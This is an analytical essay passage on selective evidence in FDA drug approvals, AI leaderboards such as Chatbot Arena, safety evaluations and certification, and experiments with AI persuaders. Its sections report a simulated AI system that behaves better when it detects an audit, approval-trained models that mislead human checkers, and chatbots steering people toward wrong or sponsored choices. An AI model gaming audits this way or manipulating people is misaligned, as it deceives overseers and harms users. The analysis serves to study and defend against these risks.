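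Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Journals reported 7 of the other 15 accurately, or 47 percent, up from about one in ten for the older drugs. The published effect was 0.29 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.24 in the FDA's data, which is half the gap for the older drugs. Reporting had improved, but the two groups of drugs differ in age and in much else, so we cannot tell from this comparison which rule or pressure was responsible.

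These studies are good evidence that selective publication misled doctors, but much weaker evidence that it misled the FDA, which had the unpublished trials and approved the drugs anyway. A drug with a modest effect can also fail many trials. Suppose a working drug succeeds in half of its trials, a useless one succeeds in 2.5 percent, and the prior probability that a drug works is 10 percent. Two successes with no failures raise that probability to 98 percent. With two failures as well, it is 92 percent, and with eight failures it is 18 percent. A regulator that counted successes and ignored failures would treat all three records alike. The 2026 draft guidance advises against this because a well-run trial that rules out any meaningful benefit can cast doubt on positive trials of the same drug, unless there is a convincing explanation for the difference.

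### Late reports and two scandals

The legal duty to post results could give doctors the information that journals leave out, but sponsors often miss the deadline. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials with results due and found that 1,722, or 40.9 percent, had reported within the one-year deadline. Another 964 reported late, bringing the total to 63.8 percent. Companies were more likely to comply than universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government, so the overall rate understates drug makers' compliance.

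More recent data suggest that delays persist. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) covers 6,763 studies linked to new drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. The average time to public posting exceeded the one-year limit. A minority of very late reports can raise the average above the limit, so it does not measure the share of sponsors that complied.

Delaying a result withholds it from everyone who decides before its release. Dai and colleagues mention two well-known cases of delay or concealment. Merck delayed releasing data from trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and GSK concealed evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers. The Vioxx trials took place after approval, and the FDA never approved Paxil for depression in teenagers, although doctors could still prescribe it to them. In both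 cases, doctors and patients made their own accept-or-reject decisions with less information than the company had.

### From two trials to one

For decades the FDA generally interpreted the legal requirement for "adequate and well-controlled investigations" to mean two such trials. In 1997 Congress made clear that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" could be enough. The FDA notice introducing the 2026 draft lists guidance on this option from 1998, 2019 and 2023, and no change in 2025.

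The FDA had begun approving many drugs on the basis of one pivotal trial well before it announced its one-trial policy. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial. Kaplan finds that since 2017, approvals have most often rested on one supporting study. Cancer drugs led this change, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, and the new policy could extend single-trial approval to fields where it has been unusual.

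In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the FDA's default. Makary was then the agency's commissioner, and Prasad ran its center for vaccines and other biological products. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. European Pharmaceutical Review notes that the journal article took the place of an official policy document.

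The official document followed in June as a draft, which does not change the law or bind the FDA or companies. It is stricter than the article about confirmatory evidence. Prasad and Makary count laboratory science, animal models and data from routine care as possible confirmatory evidence. Under the draft, strong confirmatory evidence should generally come from other well-controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. If no such evidence exists, early-phase data may be enough, but only alongside a "highly persuasive" trial that meets a long list of conditions.

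Comments on the draft closed on September 22, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Makary had resigned by then. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reports that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, had retreated from some policies Makary had announced in journal articles, including one on cell therapy. Diamantas then resigned too, effective December 4, and *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner will succeed him. The final guidance will therefore depend on people who did not announce the policy.

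Prasad and Makary accept that a second trial reduces false positives from 250 to 6 per 10,000 useless drugs. They argue that this matters less than it used to, because companies now understand how their drugs work and rarely test inert substances. They also argue that two badly designed trials prove little, that reviewers could examine one trial more closely, and that lower costs would speed up development and weaken a common excuse for high prices. They would still ask for a second trial when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the outcome is short-term or indirect.

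Their first argument depends on the prior. If one in ten candidate drugs works, 20 percent of approvals after a single trial are wrong, as in the table. If half of the candidates work, about 3 percent are wrong. The draft guidance makes the same point in general terms and suggests that the FDA may want a stricter significance level when the prior is low. The regulator must not count the same biology twice, first as a reason to expect the drug to work and then as separate confirmation that it does.

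Kaplan warns that fewer studies and a larger share of industry sponsorship weaken the evidence on safety and effectiveness. A second trial can also expose errors that are not due to chance, such as a flaw in how one group of hospitals measured the outcome, which a stricter significance level cannot correct.

The theory of selective disclosure also suggests that accepting animal studies or analyses of existing patient records in place of a second registered trial would give a company more room to select its evidence, unless the FDA asked for a list of everything the company had tried. A company has to register a second trial before it knows the result, but no such rule covers most of these other studies. A company that ran ten analyses of patient records could submit the best one as confirmation.

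Prasad and Makary expect a surge in drug development. BioCentury doubts this in *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026), arguing that the FDA was already approving drugs based on a single trial. If a surge comes, it may include weaker candidates, since the lower standard makes it more profitable to develop drugs that are unlikely to succeed.

### What approval records cannot reveal

Even a complete list of the FDA's decisions would not show how much persuasion had taken place. Suppose a regulator approves 60 of 100 drugs. It may be that 60 of the 100 work and the companies revealed everything, or that only 30 work and the companies designed their trials as the prosecutor designed the 3/7 investigation. The regulator makes no mistakes in the first case and approves 30 drugs that don't work in the second, but the approval rate is the same.

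Telling these cases apart requires knowing the prior before the pivotal trials. A company bases its belief on laboratory work, early trials and its record with similar drugs, and rarely publishes that belief as a probability. The calculation by Bates and colleagues gives only a lower limit on the company's expected chance of success, and outsiders can use it only if they know the trial's cost and the expected profit.

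Intent is just as hard to establish. A company may choose a surrogate endpoint because it makes the drug look better or because waiting for deaths would take ten years. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether the missing antidepressant trials went unpublished because sponsors never submitted them to journals or because journals rejected them. Internal documents sometimes reveal the intent, as the legal filings did for Paxil, but lawsuits involve only a few drugs and tend to concern the worst conduct.

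No one can count the approvals that full evidence would have prevented. The number of withdrawals is a poor substitute, because drugs are mostly withdrawn for causing visible harm. A drug that does nothing can stay on the market for years, since some patients recover anyway and nobody has to run the trial that would show it doesn't work.

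## What the record of AI developers' test results shows

An AI developer that publishes test scores is in much the same position as a drug company that publishes trials. It wants customers to adopt its model or a regulator to clear it, often runs the tests itself, and decides which results to release. Software tests also cost far less than clinical trials, so a developer can run many more of them. The best-documented example is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena.

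### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Visitors to Arena's site type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena converts these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and puts the probability that model *i* beats model *j* at 1/(1 + e^(β*j* − β*i*)). This method accounts for each opponent's strength and can compare models that were never paired. The published score is a rescaled β. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of votes, and one with a 10-point lead just over 51 percent.

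In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers had tested several unreleased variants of a model under code names, and that Arena had published a score only for the variant the developer released. To count the hidden variants, they collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models.

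These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker. The three months also happened to include Meta's preparations for a launch. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

Meta went further than choosing among variants by entering a Llama 4 model that ranked highly but was not the one it released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the entry to appeal to human voters. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

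### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer submits several identical copies of a model. Each copy's score is the model's true score plus noise from the votes it happens to get. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a single copy has a 16 percent chance of scoring more than one standard deviation too high. The chance that none of *N* copies scores that high is 0.84 to the power *N*. The chance that at least one does is therefore 29 percent with two copies, 82 percent with ten and 99 percent with 27.

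The number of points this adds depends on the number of votes. For evenly matched models, the standard deviation of a score is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The table shows how far, on average, the best score exceeds the true one.

| Identical copies tested | Excess in standard deviations | Excess in points, 1,000 votes each | Excess in points, 3,000 votes each |
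|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting one of Cohere's models twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They tested only one pair of each kind, so the results show that the effect exists but give little evidence of its usual size.

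Singh and colleagues relied on a simulation for that, in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which does not match. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed the simulation's estimate in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

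Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. In the simulation, the variants truly differ in strength, so the 50 points come partly from finding a better variant. LMArena's 11 points cover only the part due to luck, which disappears as new votes come in. LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

That argument works if a higher Arena score means a more useful model, but voters tend to favor bulleted lists and answers of a certain length (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). A developer with 27 variants can pick the one that best suits these tastes, and new votes will not correct the score, because the new voters have the same tastes. Private testing also gives developers data to train on. Singh and colleagues found that going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts a developer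 collected from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

### What Arena changed

LMArena replied that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It added that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

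Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every variant's score, with no option to retract it, and limiting how many variants a developer could test, for example to three at a time. Willison similarly wanted a note beside each top score giving the number of variants tested and their results.

Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on April 30, 2026, developers may still test multiple variants anonymously and withdraw them, and Arena gives the results only to the developer. The rules set no numerical limit and do not require anyone to publish the private scores. They do address luck by keeping a score that began in private testing "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release.

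The rules also make a substitution like Meta's harder. A developer that wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Once a public model's test begins, the developer cannot stop it, and Arena will publish the score. This is close to commitment in the theory's sense, but it starts only after the developer has chosen which variant to release.

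Arena now also earns money from the companies it ranks. Its paid service gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses of model performance. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualized revenue reached $100 million within eight months. By October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena could lose business if a rule forced its customers to publish their failures, though its revenue is not evidence that payment affects the rankings.

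The same report describes a new Arena ranking for alignment, based on whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. These failures matter more to approvers worried about safety than which answer voters prefer. But the ranking is less useful to these approvers if developers can choose which model variant it covers.

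### How much of a lead is real

An outsider who sees a high score usually cannot find out how many variants the developer tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden variants a developer could have tried without undermining a published lead. The number depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies make the same mistakes on a fixed set of questions, and testing more of them adds little to the chance of a lucky high score. Under a range of assumptions about similarity, 27 related variants call for as much caution as 5 to 19 independent ones.

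Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed questions. They compared 394 pairs of neighboring models from different developers. Even if no developer had hidden any variants, only three of the leads would be statistically significant. The top model's lead was one of the three, and under their two main assumptions it would remain significant with 13 to 17 hidden variants but not with 27.

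A leaderboard can overstate the winner's score even when every developer submits only one model, because ranking many entries by score favors the lucky ones. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this effect by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and re-ranking the models on each sample. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, two of 173 models tied for first place at 79.2 percent. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 percentage points too high and place 13 models in the top group. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

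The method was tested by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. A buyer can apply a correction like this without knowing how the developers behaved, but it does not correct for a model that a developer has tailored to the test.

### How far a ranking resembles an approver

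The readers of a leaderboard each decide whether to accept or reject a model for use, and they have different needs and thresholds. Their overall approval rate therefore can't be calculated by dividing a single prior by a single threshold.

The comparison best fits a company that always buys the top-ranked model. A developer gains nothing from that company by finishing second, whether by 1 point or by 50, and has no reason to win by more than a little. But the threshold is the best rival's score, which can change every week. Other readers respond gradually, for example by using a model more as its score rises. If their response is linear and they fully allow for the developer's selection of results, the developer gains nothing by controlling the evidence, as with the hiring committee. If they take scores at face value, the developer gains from every additional point.

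An AI developer's rivals can also check its reported scores, a kind of check that drug regulators seldom have. Once a model is available, anyone can run a public benchmark on it at modest cost. Rivals can expose a false score this way, but they cannot test variants that the developer never released.

### Safety reports as selected evidence

A decision to release a model is closer to the accept-or-reject case. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tied such decisions to capability thresholds they set themselves, as Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. The developer is then both sender and approver. Regulators and customers cannot observe a model's capabilities directly, so they depend on what the developer or an outside evaluator reports.

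A developer that wants to release its model hopes for a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities, and it can get one without hiding anything by not testing very hard. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a dangerous one completes a harmful task in 20 percent of attempts, while a safe one never does. After one failed attempt, the probability that the model is safe is only 56 percent. After ten failures, it is 90 percent. A report that the model "failed to complete the task" is true after one failure or ten, so an approver needs to know how many attempts the developer made and how much help the model had. An unfavorable result is easier to trust, because a developer seeking approval has little reason to exaggerate it.

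Outside evaluators can solve this problem only if they choose the tests and can publish the results without permission. If the developer can block publication, as it can with Arena's private tests of unreleased models, it can select evidence just as before. Dave and colleagues also warn of conflicts of interest when evaluators sell services to the companies they evaluate. They cite minimum conditions proposed by a group of evaluators in 2025, which cover access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should withdraw.

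The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardized protocols. Until 2025, the United States required developers to report to the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted that year, requires that when large developers release a new frontier model, they publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Neither the EU nor the California law requires developers to register each test before running it, as drug companies must for most trials, so an accurate summary can still leave out weaker or less convenient runs.

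Keeping the test secret is another possible safeguard. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which developers try to raise their scores on 13 benchmarks while customers care about somewhat different abilities. Withholding the questions and the weight given to each ability brought most scores closer to customers' satisfaction but moved a few further away. The researchers intend the simulation to suggest hypotheses, and its results depend on how they defined abilities and needs.

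### Certifying a model for declared uses

A developer or a company deploying a model can also influence approval by describing the model's uses selectively. A system might do two kinds of work equally often and fail at 2 percent of tasks of one kind and 10 percent of the other. Its overall failure rate would be 6 percent, above a certifier's limit of 5 percent. If the company declares only the easier work, the certifier tests only that and finds a failure rate of 2 percent.

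deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulates this problem. A company declares how often its system will meet each of eight kinds of task, and an auditor draws 400 test tasks in those proportions. The system passes if it fails at most 11 of them. In the two-task example, an honest declaration would pass about 0.2 percent of the time, and declaring only the easier work would pass about 89 percent of the time.

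The proposed remedy is to compare the declaration with the work the system actually does and charge the company for the difference. The charge is a penalty weight times the sum of the squared differences between declared and actual shares. In the two-task example, declaring only the easier work gives differences of 0.5 and −0.5, whose squares add up to 0.5. If a certificate is worth 1 to the company, a weight of 1 makes the charge 0.5, so the company still gains from the false declaration. A weight of 2 makes the charge 1, equal to the certificate's value.

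deVadoss ran 500 simulated cases with varying failure rates. In 421 of them, the system's true failure rate was above the limit. The last column shows how often these systems won approval anyway.

| Penalty weight | Truthful declarations | Chance of certification, all systems | Unsupported approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 21.6% | 15.0% |
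| 5 | 81.8% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 3.9% | 0.2% |

With no penalty, nearly every company tilts its declaration toward easier tasks. At a penalty weight of 10, about one in eight still does, but unsupported approvals are as rare as if every company were honest. deVadoss proves that no finite penalty can guarantee complete honesty in general, because a very small tilt raises the chance of approval by more than it raises the penalty. But a regulator can make the remaining tilts too small to matter.

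All the data are synthetic, and the remedy requires someone to observe how customers actually use the system. A cloud provider or app store might do this, but a regulator that sees only the company's own records could not. The simulated auditor is also naive, since it accepts the declared uses and applies the same pass mark whatever the company's incentives.

A truthful declaration is not enough if the system can recognize a test. In another of deVadoss's simulations, a system fails 6 percent of real tasks but cuts its failures by 60 percent whenever it detects an audit. If it always detects the audit, it passes 74 percent of the time. The proposed solution is to audit a random sample of real work and keep the selection secret until the work is done, which lowers the pass rate to 0.2 percent. An overall failure rate can also hide serious harm to a small group. If a system fails 15 percent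 of the time for 1 percent of its users and 2 percent of the time for everyone else, it passes the 400-task audit 85 percent of the time. Certifying it for that small group as well would take an audit of about 31,200 tasks.

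## What experiments with AI senders found

An experiment that isolates the effect of selection by an AI would need a sender that knows the facts but cannot misstate them, and an approver who earns more by deciding correctly. Most experiments with AI persuaders let the AI write anything, so their results mix the effect of selection with the effects of false claims and persuasive wording. Several also use models as approvers, which costs little but gives little evidence about how people would respond.

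### Models that persuade other models

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models argue for 475 claims, most of them from online debates. The approver was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, which chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The table shows how many positions it moved toward the claim on average.

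| Sender | After one message | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

These senders are all far behind current models. The stronger ones persuaded more, but the theory of Bayesian persuasion doesn't explain the size of the effect. A rational approver with an accurate prior cannot become more confident on average. If the seven positions correspond to equal steps in belief, a sender can still raise the approver's average position a little by moving its belief just past the threshold for the next position. This raises it by less than one position on average, however many rounds there are, and DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27. Unless the positions are very unevenly spaced, Llama either gave the arguments too much weight or started out too skeptical of the claims.

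The choice of approver mattered more than the choice of sender. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama by 0.23 positions, Qwen2.5-7B by 0.71 and Mistral-7B by 1.48. Even an untrained sender with 3 billion parameters moved Mistral by 1.21, about five times as much as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama.

Cheng and You then trained that small sender by rewarding it whenever Llama moved toward the claim. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38, and it became more persuasive to the two approvers it had not trained against. The reward depended only on the approver's final position, so the sender got as much reward for a successful falsehood as for a well-chosen fact. The study's 45 human participants only reviewed transcripts and judged whether Llama's reactions were reasonable.

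*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* is closer to the standard model because its approvers can only accept or reject. The sender knows whether an offer is good and writes one message to an approver who does not. Eight AI models played the sender and five played the approver in 100 everyday scenarios. When senders received the probabilities and payoffs along with instructions for Bayesian persuasion, approvers accepted 82 percent of the time if the message showed calculations and 77 percent if it used only ordinary language. Without those instructions, the acceptance rate was about 60 percent. When senders had to estimate the probabilities themselves, the rate was 82 percent with calculations, 92 percent with ordinary language, and about 80 percent without the instructions.

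The sender in this experiment may lie, and its message includes a description of its own honesty. For example, a car seller might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80 percent chance the seller is lying about it. Suppose the buyer gains 1 from a good car and loses 5 on a bad one, so the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83, and the prior is 0.82. If the seller really praised every good car and 80 percent of bad ones, praise would raise the buyer's belief to 0.85, and the buyer would accept 96 percent of cars.

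But the seller isn't bound to the 80 percent. A seller who praises every car leaves the buyer's belief at 0.82, and a rational buyer who expects this will always refuse. In the experiment's scenarios, too, an approver without information would narrowly prefer to reject. The high acceptance rates therefore suggest that the approvers believed senders who had made no binding commitment.

The statement about honesty also contributed little. When the researchers cut it from messages by DeepSeek-V3.1 that showed calculations, acceptance fell only from 98 to 95 percent. Cutting the calculations of probability and payoff reduced acceptance to 88 percent. When approvers who had instructions on Bayes' rule were told to decide only after careful calculation, their acceptance rose from 89 to 97 percent.

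People may respond to calculations in a similar way. Twenty-five volunteers with backgrounds in AI research compared pairs of messages, and several said that they had not checked the arithmetic but that including it made the argument look reasonable. They rated the messages and did not have to accept or reject anything.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, a very small sender, on about 1,700 successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3.1 raised its acceptance rate with calculations from 51 percent to 95 percent.

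### Advisers who argue for a randomly chosen side

In two experiments with people, a random draw decided whether the adviser argued for the right answer or the wrong one. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online, 888 of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with one of the other 354 people, who earned money by persuading them. The persuader had to argue for the wrong answer on about half of the questions, so false statements were part of the design. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful.

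In the other experiment, run in April and May 2026, participants chose between two index funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. For any given investment, one fund always paid more than the other. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had the chatbot GPT-5 mini promote a randomly chosen fund with whatever arguments it chose. Other participants got advice from laypeople or from people who reported working as financial advisers, all of whom earned a commission if the participant chose a particular fund.

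The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The last column averages the two before it, giving the percentage an approver could expect if the adviser were equally likely to take either side.

| Decision and adviser | No advice | Adviser argues for the right choice | Adviser argues for the wrong choice | Average with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 | 82 | 55 | 69 |
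| Quiz, paid human | 70 | 78 | 62 | 70 |
| Funds, chatbot | 64 | 87 | 34 | 61 |
| Funds, chatbot provided by the investor's bank | 64 | 90 | 35 | 63 |
| Funds, paid layperson | 64 | 80 | 49 | 64 |
| Funds, paid professional | 64 | 82 | 38 | 60 |

On average, the advice did not help. The small differences between the last column and the no-advice column could easily be due to chance. The judge facing the 3/7 investigation also gains nothing on average, although that investigation's results are informative. In these experiments, however, people followed recommendations that were in effect coin tosses, and their gains when the adviser was right roughly cancelled their losses when it was wrong.

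The AI advisers had larger effects than paid laypeople in both directions. An approver whose AI adviser is usually right would therefore gain more than the table suggests, and one whose adviser always argues for approval could lose more.

Telling investors about a conflict of interest left the chatbot's influence on them about the same. In the bank version, another participant played the bank, and investors knew that this person's bonus depended on which fund the investors chose. They did not know which fund earned the bonus, but they could have suspected that the bank's chatbot would recommend it.

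One possible reason is that people don't expect an AI to have an agenda. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu, who found that people listen more to opposing views when told that an AI wrote them. Participants considered the AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading than a person.

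The chatbot's advice also misled investors who could choose well alone. Among those who put at least 67 of their 100 units per period into the fund, 88 percent chose correctly without advice, but only 48 percent did when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. The right fund for these investors also had the lower management fee, so some of the 88 percent may have followed a rule of thumb, such as picking the lower fee. It is easier to argue someone out of a rule of thumb than out of a calculation.

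Some quiz takers became more skeptical of Claude after it argued for a wrong answer while they remained at least 80 percent confident in the right one. They then followed its advice 60 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent otherwise. Liu and colleagues found no similar drop for human persuaders. An approver can learn this way only if they already know some of the answers.

### A chatbot that recommends sponsored books

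Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a choice that is closer to selecting from a long file. In two preregistered experiments in January and February 2026, 2,012 regular readers of e-books each chose a book from a catalog of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw, so sponsored books would make up 20 percent of choices by chance.

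The last column shows how well participants could identify the promoted books afterward. It is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that lists sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 27% | 4% |
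| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 41% | 10% |

The chat format made little difference compared with the instruction to persuade. Labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. The evidence for this is slightly weaker than for the other comparisons because the group with labels took part a few weeks after the group without them, but any effect of the labels was clearly much smaller than the effect of persuasion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored but did not connect this to what the chatbot told them.

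An approver who doesn't discount the sender's advice at all after a warning is naive in the theory's sense, but the participants may not have lost much. The chatbot retrieved books that matched each person's request, and sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book was as likely to suit them as any other. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences among the five groups. In each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, a net shift of about 5 percent of participants from the book to the money followed when they learned which books were sponsored. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can redirect people's choices, but it doesn't show that the new choices were worse.

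### Checked quotations and training on approval

Debate experiments come closer to giving the judge evidence that a sender cannot forge. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and co-authors, models argued about a story that the judge had not read, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in it. When two models argued for opposite answers, human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who saw no arguments. For model judges, accuracy was 76 percent with debate and 48 percent without arguments. Judges did worse when a single model argued for an assigned answer, which fits the theory's prediction about rival advocates.

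The debaters could not forge quotations, but they could choose which passages to quote and make false claims about what a passage meant.

Also in 2024, Jiaxin Wen and co-authors tested what happens when developers train a model on human approval without telling it to mislead anyone. After the training, people who had a few minutes to check each answer accepted more answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 points on programming problems. This matches the earlier prediction that an AI rewarded for every conviction will learn to report "guilty" more often.

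### Consultants who challenged an AI's analysis

Approvers can try to protect themselves by questioning the AI. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they asked it to justify its analysis or pointed out problems, it mostly defended its original conclusion. It first added statistics, then apologies and flattery, and finally a wider mix of arguments. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis.

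Reports of the study give different numbers of participants. Walsh's 72 consultants are those who tried to validate GPT-4's answers, and the researchers examined 4,339 prompts. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants in the study at 244. The 72 are presumably the members of that group who challenged the AI.

In this study, GPT-4 could write anything, true or false, but was not told to favor a brand, so its behavior may reflect a tendency to stand by earlier answers more than an attempt to win approval. Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation is not clearly a mistake. The study is better evidence of how one old model responded to challenges than of how often those responses led consultants to make worse decisions.

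Walsh's article recommends checking facts outside the conversation, because an AI that selected the first set of evidence will also select what it offers in reply to a challenge. This advice doesn't depend on GPT-4's motives.

Asking for reasons may not help either. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports on an experiment in which AI recommendations without reasons brought evaluators' decisions to pass or reject submissions closer to those of four experts. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports research suggesting that explanations can increase trust without increasing accuracy. Both are secondhand business accounts, so this is weak evidence. The result would fit the model by Li and colleagues in which hiding an AI's reasons can improve decisions, but also the simpler explanation that fluent reasons make wrong recommendations harder to reject.

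### When the approver is a model

Some organizations now use models to approve or reject claims, code and the work of other models. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested how models in this role handle conflicting evidence. The models checked real-world claims against evidence that human annotators had collected, and could answer that the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. They saw the evidence on both sides, and no sender hid any of it.

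On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four recent models gave one-sided verdicts 21 to 48 percent of the time. One example was the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence included a general refutation for healthy people and a warning about prolonged N95 use by patients with lung disease. A panel of three older models judged the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

A less careful user would get higher error rates than these. Xu's instructions described in detail when to answer "conflicting", told the judges not to reduce such cases to a single direction, and gave three worked examples. When the instructions only named the four answers, the error rates for the four recent models rose to between 59 and 64 percent.

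The judges often seemed able to recognize a conflict that they had ignored in their verdicts. Xu showed them the same evidence in a new conversation and asked only whether it was materially two-sided. The two judges whose answers passed a validity check said yes on about two-thirds of the claims where they had wrongly picked a side, and on less than 12 percent of the claims where a one-sided verdict had been correct. An organization could therefore ask about conflict as a separate step before requesting a verdict. Having the judges first break a claim into parts also helped three of the four, but it led to more false reports of conflict.

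The judges also gave one-sided verdicts when there was too little evidence, at roughly similar rates, so the errors are not specific to conflicting evidence. The conflict labels come from the dataset, and Xu did not complete an independent check of them, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with the labels.

These results mean that disclosing unfavorable evidence to a model may hurt a sender less than the theory predicts. A rational approver gives each disclosed item its proper weight, but a model that settles on one side may ignore evidence for the other. This failure can also hurt the sender, because the model may settle on rejection and ignore the favorable evidence.

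### Separating selection from rhetoric

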